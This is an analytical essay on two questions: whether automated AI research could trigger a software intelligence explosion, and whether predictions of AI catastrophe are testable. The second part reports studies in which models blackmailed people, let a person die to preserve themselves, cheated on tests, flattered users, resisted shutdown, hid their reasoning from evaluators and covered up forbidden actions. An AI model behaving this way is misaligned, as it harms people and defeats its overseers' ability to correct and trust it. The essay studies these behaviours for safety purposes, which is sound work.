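The economist William Nordhaus designed tests for a similar thesis, that cheap computing and AI would make the whole economy grow faster and faster, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (circulated in 2015, published in 2021). Nordhaus argued that this depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs, such as labour. If it replaces them easily, businesses spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper. If it doesn't, the money goes to whatever computers can't do, and the slowest part of the economy limits growth in the rest.

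If computing improves by 40% a year and accounts for 5% of the economy's costs, it adds about two percentage points to growth. It would add 20 points if its share rose to 50%, but only 0.4 if its share fell to 1%.

Nordhaus worked out what economic statistics should show if a singularity were near. For example, productivity growth should speed up, and capital should take a rising share of national income. Five of his seven tests came out negative. Capital's share of income and computing's share of capital were both rising, but so slowly that he put any singularity roughly a century away.

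Anyone can repeat these tests with public data, and Nordhaus derived them from the thesis before looking at the results. But they would give little warning of a software explosion. AI laboratories employ so few people that their research could accelerate greatly before national statistics showed it.

### The Jones model

Most work on the software thesis uses a model that the economist Charles Jones developed to explain economic growth. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured for example by how little compute it needs to reach a fixed score. L is research labour, K is the compute available for experiments, and F(L, K) is the research effort they produce together. Leaving out a constant:

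growth rate of A = A^(−β) × F(L, K)^λ

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves, and λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra effort. If researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1.

Now suppose AI does all the research and compute doesn't limit it. Better software provides more or better researchers, so research effort grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes:

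growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research. An explosion requires r to be above 1, so that each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If r is exactly 1, software keeps improving at a constant percentage rate. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the AI researchers improve, and progress slows down.

### Estimating the returns

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, estimated r from OpenAI's growth after late 2022. They assumed that software had been improving at a steady rate. If so, ideas must have been getting harder to find just fast enough to offset the growth in research effort, and r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort.

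They used continuous growth rates, where a rate of g means multiplying by e^g each year:

- Software improved at a rate of 1.1, which means it tripled each year.
- Compute grew at 1.3, or 3.7 times a year.
- Research staff grew at 0.85, or 2.3 times a year.

They also needed to know how much compute matters compared with staff. They set the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute at 0.67, so that 1% more compute produces 0.67% more effort. This figure came from OpenAI's budget. In 2024 the company spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which makes compute 59% of the total, and a fuller count gives about 75%. Using budget shares this way assumes that a company spends its money where it does the most good. The result is:

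growth of effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

This value of r is just below the threshold, but small changes to the inputs would push it above. Epoch AI estimates that the training efficiency of language models doubles every 5 to 14 months (95% interval). Using those two limits in the same calculation gives an r of 1.4 and 0.5, respectively.

Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting published papers. With this measure, their central estimates of r were above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. But a count of papers on language misses ideas borrowed from other fields. For example, residual connections, a standard part of today's language models, owe a lot to research on images.

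OpenAI's own staff and compute are an incomplete measure of research effort because the company also uses ideas from universities. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise the estimate of r.

### The compute bottleneck

All of these estimates describe what happens when labour and compute grow together. In a software-only explosion, the number of AI researchers grows but the compute for their experiments doesn't. With an elasticity of 0.67, labour accounts for only a third of research effort, so the condition for an explosion becomes:

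(1 − 0.67) × r > 1

An r of 0.96 then counts as only about 0.32, and the estimates based on paper counts also fall below 1. The correction could be even larger. If research strictly needs both labour and compute, extra researchers eventually achieve nothing, and there is no explosion however large r is.

The table shows what the estimates imply if β is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes six months.

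| Effective returns | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 months | 3.4 months | 1.7 months |
| 0.96 | 6 months | 6.7 months | 7.7 months |
| 0.32 | 6 months | 40 months | 35 years |

Returns of 0.96 and 1 would be hard to tell apart for years. Even with returns of 1.2, the first ten doublings would take almost three years, which is fast but slower than the word "explosion" suggests. The bottleneck matters far more than whether returns are slightly above or below 1.

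### The case for an explosion

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that an explosion is plausible. They estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, a compromise between eight months for training a language model and about four for running one. They judge that research effort has grown more slowly than efficiency, so r is above 1. Doubling every six months is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year, which gives an r of 1.2 in Ho and Whitfill's calculation.

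Their estimate also leaves out improvements that let AI do something new. For example, training a model to act as a helpful assistant made it much more useful but no cheaper to run. Counting such improvements would raise the estimates of software growth and r, but nobody has a good way to count them.

Eth and Davidson accept that limited compute and long training runs would slow progress, but think AI researchers could find ways around both. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If this requirement fell exactly as fast as software improved, the compute bottleneck would disappear from the model. It would remain if researchers had to test ideas on AI systems close to the largest in use, because those systems would keep getting more powerful too.

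Existing data can't settle whether AI will speed up its own development. Whitfill and a co-author found that compute and labour could replace each other, but found the opposite once they allowed for experiments having to be near the largest scale. The Jones model was also made for very different conditions. In the economy as a whole, research effort grows by a few per cent a year, but after automation it might grow a thousandfold in a few years. The model has no limit on how much work researchers can do at once, although some experiments have to wait for the results of others. It also treats smarter researchers as equivalent to more researchers.

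### Experiments that could separate the two sides

Ho and Whitfill think new experiments would now be more useful than further analysis of old data. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and measuring how much they discover. Suppose a laboratory gives some teams four times as much compute as others. If λ is 1, those teams should make progress about 2.5 times as fast if the elasticity is 0.67, but only about 1.3 times as fast if it is 0.2. A result near 2.5 would count against an explosion, and one near 1.3 would count against the bottleneck.

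A low elasticity wouldn't by itself establish an explosion. Redoing the whole calculation with an elasticity of 0.2 gives effective returns of 0.94 using Ho and Whitfill's figure for software progress, and 1.18 using Eth and Davidson's. The two sides would then have to settle how fast software is improving.

Another experiment would take algorithms that worked well in small training runs and try them in much larger ones. If the algorithms kept their advantage, AI researchers could do most of their work in small experiments, which would weaken the case for a bottleneck. The case for an explosion would be weaker if the advantage shrank with scale, because researchers would then need large experiments. One reason to expect some shrinkage is that Kaplan's scaling law went wrong partly because of settings that distorted results in small models.

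Researchers could also separate the effects of data and algorithms by training models with every combination of old and new data and algorithms. If most of the improvement came from better data, an intelligence explosion would be somewhat less likely, because a laboratory can't get more data through reasoning alone. This is the weakest of the three tests, since AI can also improve data by filtering it, writing practice problems and checking the answers.

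The best place to run these experiments is inside a leading AI company, because testing an algorithm at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model. Such a company would have good commercial reasons to keep the results secret.

A laboratory could also test the thesis more directly by giving a team of AI systems working as researchers a fixed amount of compute and no human help, then timing each doubling in the efficiency of the software they produce. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months, the third would take 4.5 months with effective returns of 1.2 and 15 months with returns of 0.32. Even poor measurements would be likely to detect that difference.

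### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence from 2026 comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Bot Mutiny describes in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work.

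METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR estimated a factor of about two on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

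The cause is less certain than the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and thought other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was responsible.

Some of METR's reasons may be among the evidence that Anthropic redacted because it could help other developers. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. METR did list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

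According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. This gap is particularly unfortunate because the analysis bears directly on the disagreement between Eth and Davidson and their critics. Mowshowitz also notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in the pace before or after. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend, but outsiders can't test them.

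Anthropic's own statements are a poor substitute for testing. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models posed little risk from automated research, and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic's survey of its staff was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models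 was low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold of exactly two is hard to apply when the speedup is measured this imprecisely.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains Anthropic's separate threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. Progress must be twice as fast as the best rate sustained before AI contributed much, and automation must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic can meet the threshold by either observing such acceleration or expecting it. According to Cotra's post of 6 November, Anthropic had just written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. Counting expectations is reasonable in a rule for taking precautions, but a company that meets the threshold by expecting acceleration provides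 no new evidence about whether it is right.

### Faster progress and progress that feeds on itself

AI could double the pace of research without starting an explosion. A company that improved its researchers' tools only once would also see faster progress for a while. The explosion thesis requires improvements to keep producing larger speed-ups.

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Progress comes partly from training with more compute, which AI hasn't sped up. So if the overall pace of progress has doubled, software progress must have sped up by more, perhaps by a factor of two to three after allowing for uncertainty about AI's share. Software progress needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up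 in software progress, which gives a factor of four to nine.

Cotra raises the required speed-up to about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. This agreement is weak evidence, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down. The required speed-up also depends on the assumed split. With Ho and Whitfill's elasticity of 0.67, it is the cube instead of the square, which gives 8 to 27. The reported 12 is also within that range, so it doesn't rule out a serious compute bottleneck.

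Keeping progress at the new speed is harder than reaching it. In the Jones model, software can improve twice as fast indefinitely only if research effort also grows twice as fast. Suppose labour and compute matter equally, and compute and human staff keep growing at the rates Ho and Whitfill used. The speed-up that AI gives each researcher would then have to grow about ninefold every year. If it grew more slowly, progress would gradually slow.

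METR's result is therefore only modest evidence for an explosion. People who expect one predicted some acceleration by now, but so did many people who expect limited compute to prevent one. A second measurement in late 2027 would be more informative. If it were independent of the first and equally precise, it would have to show progress at about three times the old rate for chance to be an unlikely explanation of the increase from 1.9. METR would also have to choose its method in advance, because different analyses of the 2026 data already disagree by more than that increase.

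### What OpenAI measured

The figures from OpenAI measure success on tasks, not overall progress. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23% in March. They succeeded on 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers ran up bills of $23,000 a day for such agents.

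The tasks AI can't do limit how much it can speed up research. Suppose AI could do 46% of all research work instantly. People would still have to do the other 54%, so research would go only about 1.85 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, people's share of the work would have to fall to 10%. This calculation leaves out the help people get on tasks AI can't finish alone, and any extra experiments that agents make worthwhile.

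Measures of activity probably exaggerate progress. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with those figures. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

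OpenAI's data are still useful for following the trend. If the share of completed tasks levelled off at around 60% during 2027, that would count against full automation arriving soon. But a share of 95% would not alone show that AI is speeding up its own development, because the remaining 5% of tasks might take up most of the research time.

### The AI Futures Project's shorter forecasts

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their forecasts had hardly changed. By November the AI Futures Project expected AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Its forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

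Lifland and colleagues' main reason was METR's report, which by their calculation implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even under the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They published this failure prominently and looked for explanations, but reached no firm conclusion.

They then made new forecasts in several ways:

| Method | When AI could replace the best human AI researchers |
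|---|---|
| Extend the trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their model that match METR's result | February 2027 |

The last method is the least convincing. A model that gave less than a 4% chance to what happened may be wrong, and the few runs that match could do so for the wrong reasons. If the runs must also match an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast date moves later. The other three methods are simpler, and their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all of them depend heavily on one year of data from one company.

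The simpler forecasts also don't assume an explosion, because they extend existing trends without adding any further acceleration from automation. If AI did replace the best researchers in 2027, that would confirm the forecast about automation, but the test of the explosion thesis would only be starting.

### Erdil's case for a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the evidence is too weak to put much confidence in an intelligence explosion. In a discussion with Kokotajlo (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel 2026), Erdil described the thesis as a feedback loop that, with roughly fixed compute and data, improves efficiency by many orders of magnitude before it dies out, and might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil put the chance of such an explosion within three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date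 for full automation is 2040.

The disagreement is smaller than those dates suggest. If Erdil gives a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 and Kokotajlo gives 50%, an explosion would favour Kokotajlo's view by 2.5 to 1 and its absence would favour Erdil's by 1.6 to 1, so neither outcome would refute either view. Both think the chance is high enough that the world needs a serious plan.

Erdil made some predictions that people can check sooner. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam, and to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. These predictions are useful tests of his judgement, but they don't test his disagreement with Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence by then and so ought to expect both. A prediction about how much less compute AI will need for a fixed task would be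 a better test of that disagreement.

### What would show each thesis wrong

A company might automate its research without an explosion following, so the two theses need separate tests. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that existing evidence isn't good enough to forecast automated research. Fair criteria might look like this:

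| Thesis | What would show it wrong | By when |
|---|---|---|
| AI is already speeding up AI progress substantially | A repeat of METR's assessment, with the same method, finds a speed-up due to AI of less than 1.2 | End of 2027 |
| Companies will soon automate AI research | No company has kept up its pace of research for three months without human researchers | End of 2029 |
| Automated research will feed on itself | With compute fixed, the third doubling of software efficiency takes longer than the first | Three years after a company automates its research |
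| Limited compute will prevent an explosion | In the same trial, the third doubling takes less than 80% as long as the first | Three years after a company automates its research |
| There will be no explosion before 2029 | AI makes ten years' worth of software progress, at the 2025 rate, within six months | End of 2028 |

Nobody on either side has agreed to these criteria, and some of the numbers are debatable. The 2029 deadline for automation is later than the AI Futures Project's main forecast because Kokotajlo said automation might take until then. If the third doubling took between 80% and 100% as long as the first, the question would remain open.

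The two tests with fixed compute have no set date because nobody knows when a company will automate its research. If no company has done so by the end of 2029, the forecast of early automation will have failed, but the explosion thesis will still be untested. Laboratories could get earlier evidence by running a small version of the trial now, with AI agents improving the training of a small model. If, by the end of 2028, the third doubling had taken longer than the first, the result would count against the explosion thesis, though its supporters could fairly reply that more capable agents might do better.

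Outsiders would also need to learn the result. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk even though Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence. A company could accept similar terms for a fixed-compute trial, keeping the algorithms secret but letting an evaluator publish how long each doubling took.

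## Whether predictions of AI catastrophe can be tested

Laboratories could test the explosion thesis on a small scale before they automate their research. The catastrophe thesis, that a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at almost every mental task) would kill everyone, is harder to test. The most direct test is to build one, but if the thesis is correct, nobody would survive to use the result.

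### The thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the thesis its best-known form in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and present understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The argument runs roughly like this:

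- Developers don't write an AI's goals. They adjust its parameters until it behaves well in training, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour.
- A mature AI will therefore want things that nobody intended. Its preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".
- A superintelligence could get what it wants, and people would die as a side effect, even if it didn't hate them.
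- Developers can correct an AI only while it is too weak to resist. Their methods have to work the first time on an AI that is strong enough to win.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and produced people who enjoy ice cream. A taste for ice cream would have been hard to predict from that selection pressure.

The thesis is falsifiable in Popper's sense, because it would be refuted if people built even one superintelligence this way and lived alongside it. A few months without a catastrophe wouldn't refute it, since the AI might be waiting for a better moment and the thesis sets no time limit. The test also requires building a superintelligence, so people can't use it to find out beforehand whether the thesis is true.

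### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, compare the book's method to theology. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and they wrote partly to answer critics who say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the question. Their charge has three premises:

- A theory that predicts what superintelligences will do, but nothing about earlier systems, is "functionally unfalsifiable".
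- Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no clear predictions about earlier systems.
- Whenever new evidence has seemed to contradict the theory, Yudkowsky and Soares have said that the two were compatible all along.

Barnett and his co-founders want the theory behind predictions of AI catastrophe to have passed some test on AI that already exists. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof.

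### Predicting the end but not the path

Defenders of the thesis reply that people can sometimes predict how something will end without predicting what happens on the way. Someone playing chess against Stockfish, a very strong program, can't predict its moves but can be confident of losing. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute could decay at any time, but it will almost certainly have decayed within an hour.

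Confidence in the chess and radioactive decay predictions comes from earlier tests. Stockfish has beaten many people, and physicists have measured the decay of many atoms, but nobody has observed a superintelligence. The chess example also assumes that the AI is playing against us, which is the point the two sides dispute. Theories that forecast a distant outcome usually forecast something sooner as well. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be in the sky next month.

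A commenter on a forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues defends the thesis differently. The commenter argues that dangerous behaviour may not appear, or may be trivial to correct, until AI is very capable, and that a logical argument can justify concern without an experiment. That is true, but a logical argument depends on its premises, and some of these are empirical. Researchers can study how closely training controls what an AI does in new situations, even if they can't yet study a superintelligence.

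People can't test the prediction of AI catastrophe before it matters, so the premise that it is functionally unfalsifiable is correct in that sense. This doesn't show that the prediction is false, because a claim can be true even if nobody can check it in time.

### Did the theory predict anything earlier?

Barnett and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee today's language models, or that AI this good at language and reasoning would be so easy to make friendly. Yudkowsky's forecast about an AI winning an olympiad gold medal was better than Christiano's, but it was about the speed of progress, not an AI's goals.

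At least one earlier prediction was about what an AI would want. It appeared on Arbital, a website for which Yudkowsky wrote most of the material on AI. The prediction was that an AI that understands that it runs on a computer, and that it can do nothing once someone shuts it down, would by default start looking for ways to avoid being shut down. Today's leading models can explain all this about themselves, but outside contrived experiments they mostly let people switch them off.

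Defenders reply that a model that understood its position would also know that resistance would fail. That may be true, but the prediction then applies only once an AI could win, rather than once it understands its situation, and by then a test is too late. By Lakatos's standard, this revision is degenerating unless it yields a new prediction. Researchers could already test one possible prediction, that models in a simulated company will resist shutdown more often as their apparent chance of success rises.

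### Alien or human?

Yudkowsky and Soares do cite present behaviour as evidence. The book's online appendix lists six kinds of case:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people and schemed in tests.
- Several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok, xAI's chatbot, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
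- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users into delusion, psychosis or suicide.

They say one would expect these cases if AIs have "alien drives", but not if making AIs nice were easy.

Barnett and his co-founders answer that these behaviours are all human, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They add that such behaviour is rare. The forum user S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, replies that GPT-4o also developed an odd fixation on spirals. S.K. notes that Grok's instructions had only told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims it could support, and that hardly any person would respond by playing MechaHitler.

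Neither side has an operational definition of "alien". A model that learned from human writing will probably misbehave in ways that look human, however it works internally, so the list can't settle whether such models are alien. The answer may also matter less than both sides suggest. Another commenter on the forum copy calls the issue a red herring, because a selfish human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too.

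In the blackmail test, a model reading a fictional organisation's emails learns that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the blackmail mainly to a gap in Anthropic's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, so the model hadn't learned how to behave when it could act by itself. The researchers think it fell back on what it had read about AIs, including science fiction. It also misbehaved more often when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude.

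This supports Barnett and his co-founders' explanation of the blackmail, since a model that copies human stories doesn't need alien drives to blackmail someone. But it also supports Yudkowsky and Soares's other point, that making AIs nice isn't easy, because training that had worked well enough in chats failed when the setting changed.

### Evidence that can count only one way

If a model's misbehaviour raises confidence in a theory, good behaviour has to lower it. Suppose someone is 80% confident in the catastrophe thesis and thinks there is an even chance that the next model will try blackmail in a test. If blackmail would raise their confidence to 90%, its absence must lower it to 70%. If its absence lowered their confidence by less, their average confidence across the two outcomes would be above 80%, and they should have raised it before the test.

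Yudkowsky and Soares come close to breaking this rule. They count the six cases in their favour but dismiss friendly behaviour as weak evidence because developers trained the models to be friendly. They have a good reason. If a friendly model and a hostile one would both say "I'm here to help" 99% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1. But that reason applies only to behaviour that developers trained directly, and good behaviour in situations unlike the training should still count as some evidence.

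Barnett and colleagues compare this suspicion to suspecting a co-worker who brings in homemade cookies of wanting to poison everyone. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we know that hardly any co-workers are poisoners, but nobody has comparable statistics for highly capable AIs. The critics are also one-sided themselves. They count millions of harmless conversations as evidence against the theory, but when a model misbehaves, they classify the behaviour as human and don't count it as evidence for the theory.

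Evan Hubinger works at Anthropic on alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. His position depends on a reason to think that alignment will get harder, not on today's models being secretly hostile. Evidence about newer models could support or weaken that reason.

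### Is falsifiability symmetric?

The main rival thesis is that developers can keep correcting AI as it becomes more capable. Barnett and his co-founders point out that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, found problems and fixed them. They see no sharp line between an AI too weak to resist and one strong enough to kill everyone. They note that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and say that AIs will pass through a similar stage.

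*Alignment is not solved*, an essay by an AI alignment researcher, offers another reason for optimism. It argues that if people can work out how to align a superintelligence, an automated researcher of human ability can too, and that such a researcher is in sight. The argument depends on people being able to work this out, and no current experiment can show that they can.

All the evidence for repeated correction comes from AIs that couldn't have won a fight with humanity. Even if capabilities rise gradually, there will be a first AI that could win, and developers' experience will help only if its faults resemble those of the weaker AIs before it. So the optimists' thesis also can't be decisively tested until such an AI exists.

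This has led to a long forum dispute over whether falsifiability is symmetric. Some defenders of the catastrophe thesis say that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. On this view, calling a theory unfalsifiable only means that it makes the same predictions as its rival, at least for now, so the rival is equally unfalsifiable. People who call only the catastrophe thesis unfalsifiable would then be making a criticism that applies equally to their own theory.

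Others reply that falsifiability, as usually defined, is a property of a single claim, so one of two rival claims can be falsifiable while the other is not.

The critics of symmetry are right about the definition, but its defenders are right about evidence. If both theses predict that the next model will behave well, good behaviour can't favour either. If they give different probabilities, each result must favour one side, though not necessarily equally strongly. Suppose optimists give a 90% chance that a safety fix will carry over to a new situation, and pessimists, who say that anything could happen, give it 50%. Success favours the optimists by 1.8 to 1, and failure favours the pessimists by 5 to 1. A theory that allows for either result loses a little support whenever its more specific rival predicts correctly.

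In practice, the optimists' prediction can be harder to refute than the pessimists', which is the reverse of the usual complaint. If a superintelligence left people alive, they could see that Yudkowsky and Soares had been wrong, but nobody would be left to see that the optimists had been wrong if repeated correction failed completely. A smaller failure, such as an AI that escaped correction for a month and did serious but limited damage, could still refute the optimists in time. Barnett and his co-founders ought to expect failures of this kind before any larger one, because their argument depends on a stage at which people can notice and fix problems.

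### Does good behaviour carry over?

Researchers can already test whether good behaviour that an AI learns in one kind of situation carries over to others. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends heavily on the answer, as does the optimists' argument.

Kutasov and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different extra training. They then measured how often each copy misbehaved, averaged over three kinds of fictional scenario in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

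| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI resists very similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI resists them and reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises people about their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last result is the most surprising because the advice came from ordinary chats in which the person had the dilemma and the AI had nothing to gain, yet it worked as well as 28 times as much text about temptations like those in the test. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and when the team skipped this step, the rate was 19%.

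The team then ran a broader automated audit for many other kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best overall. Training directly on temptations like those in the test had reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on the audit, so it mostly made the problem harder to detect. Anthropic had used that method for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

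In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although they weren't about blackmail. On a smaller model, the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These experiments rely on the auxiliary assumption that the model treats the test scenario as real. Anthropic finished pretraining both models before it published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data couldn't have included it. But Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story. If so, the new training may have changed which story the model tells, and not what it would do if it treated the danger as real. They also acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't try.

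Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different sets of values, then gave both the same alignment training. The models learned different values. As Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, examples of good behaviour evidently don't determine what a model learns from them, but developers could influence the result by choosing the documents.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they beat methods from 28 experienced human researchers. This supports the optimists' hope of automating alignment research, at least for problems that a benchmark can score, although a 4.7-fold increase in model size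 is a very small step towards a superintelligence.

Anthropic's interpretability team was less encouraging in December, when *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a summary by people who study the models rather than a new experiment, but Anthropic has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. The summary is also consistent with the May results, in which some training carried over well but the most obvious kind didn't.

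### What each side should have expected

Neither side recorded predictions for these experiments, so any comparison is a reconstruction. The table gives a reasonable guess at what each view implied.

| Result | If training can't reliably set an AI's goals | If AIs mostly learn what developers train |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of resisting temptation hardly helped with similar temptations | Expected | Surprising |
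| Advice to users almost eliminated misbehaviour in the test | Surprising | Fairly expected |
| Sonnet 4.5 passed the blackmail test but misbehaved elsewhere | Expected | Fairly surprising |
| Fixes worked on models up to 4.7 times as large | Fairly surprising | Expected |

On this reading, the results count against both the strong claim that developers have hardly any control over what an AI learns and the equally simple reply that "you do get what you train for". Developers sometimes got what they trained for, after trying several methods and measuring which ones worked. An optimist can say that engineering normally works this way, while a pessimist can say that the method fails if developers have only one try.

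In a better test, each side could state, before a company trains its next model, how likely the company's safety training is to cut misbehaviour by at least 80% in a kind of situation that an outside evaluator keeps secret. Repeating this for several generations would show whether alignment gets harder as models become more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares should become less confident if the training kept working in the secret situations, and the optimists should become less confident if it worked less well with each generation.

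The test would be less informative if models recognised it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so evaluators can learn less from reading what it writes. Lindsey's team now works on detecting misbehaviour from a model's internal activity. Lindsey also says that Claude and other AIs have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. All this makes the absence of visible plots less reassuring than it was when Barnett and his co-founders wrote in 2025, though none of it amounts to plotting to kill everyone.

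### Precautions without a test

Popper's criterion addresses whether a claim is good science, which is a separate question from whether to take precautions against what it predicts. A person can agree that nobody has tested the catastrophe thesis properly and still want to slow AI development, just as someone can refuse to eat an unfamiliar mushroom without a theory of why it might be poisonous.

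The argument for precautions is that waiting for proof makes sense only if people can recover from being wrong. Precautions can also be justified even if catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose that pausing AI development for a year would remove a tenth of the risk of everyone dying, and that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. The pause would then result in 6 million deaths that AI would have prevented. With 8 billion people alive, the pause would save more lives than it would lose if the risk is above 0.75%.

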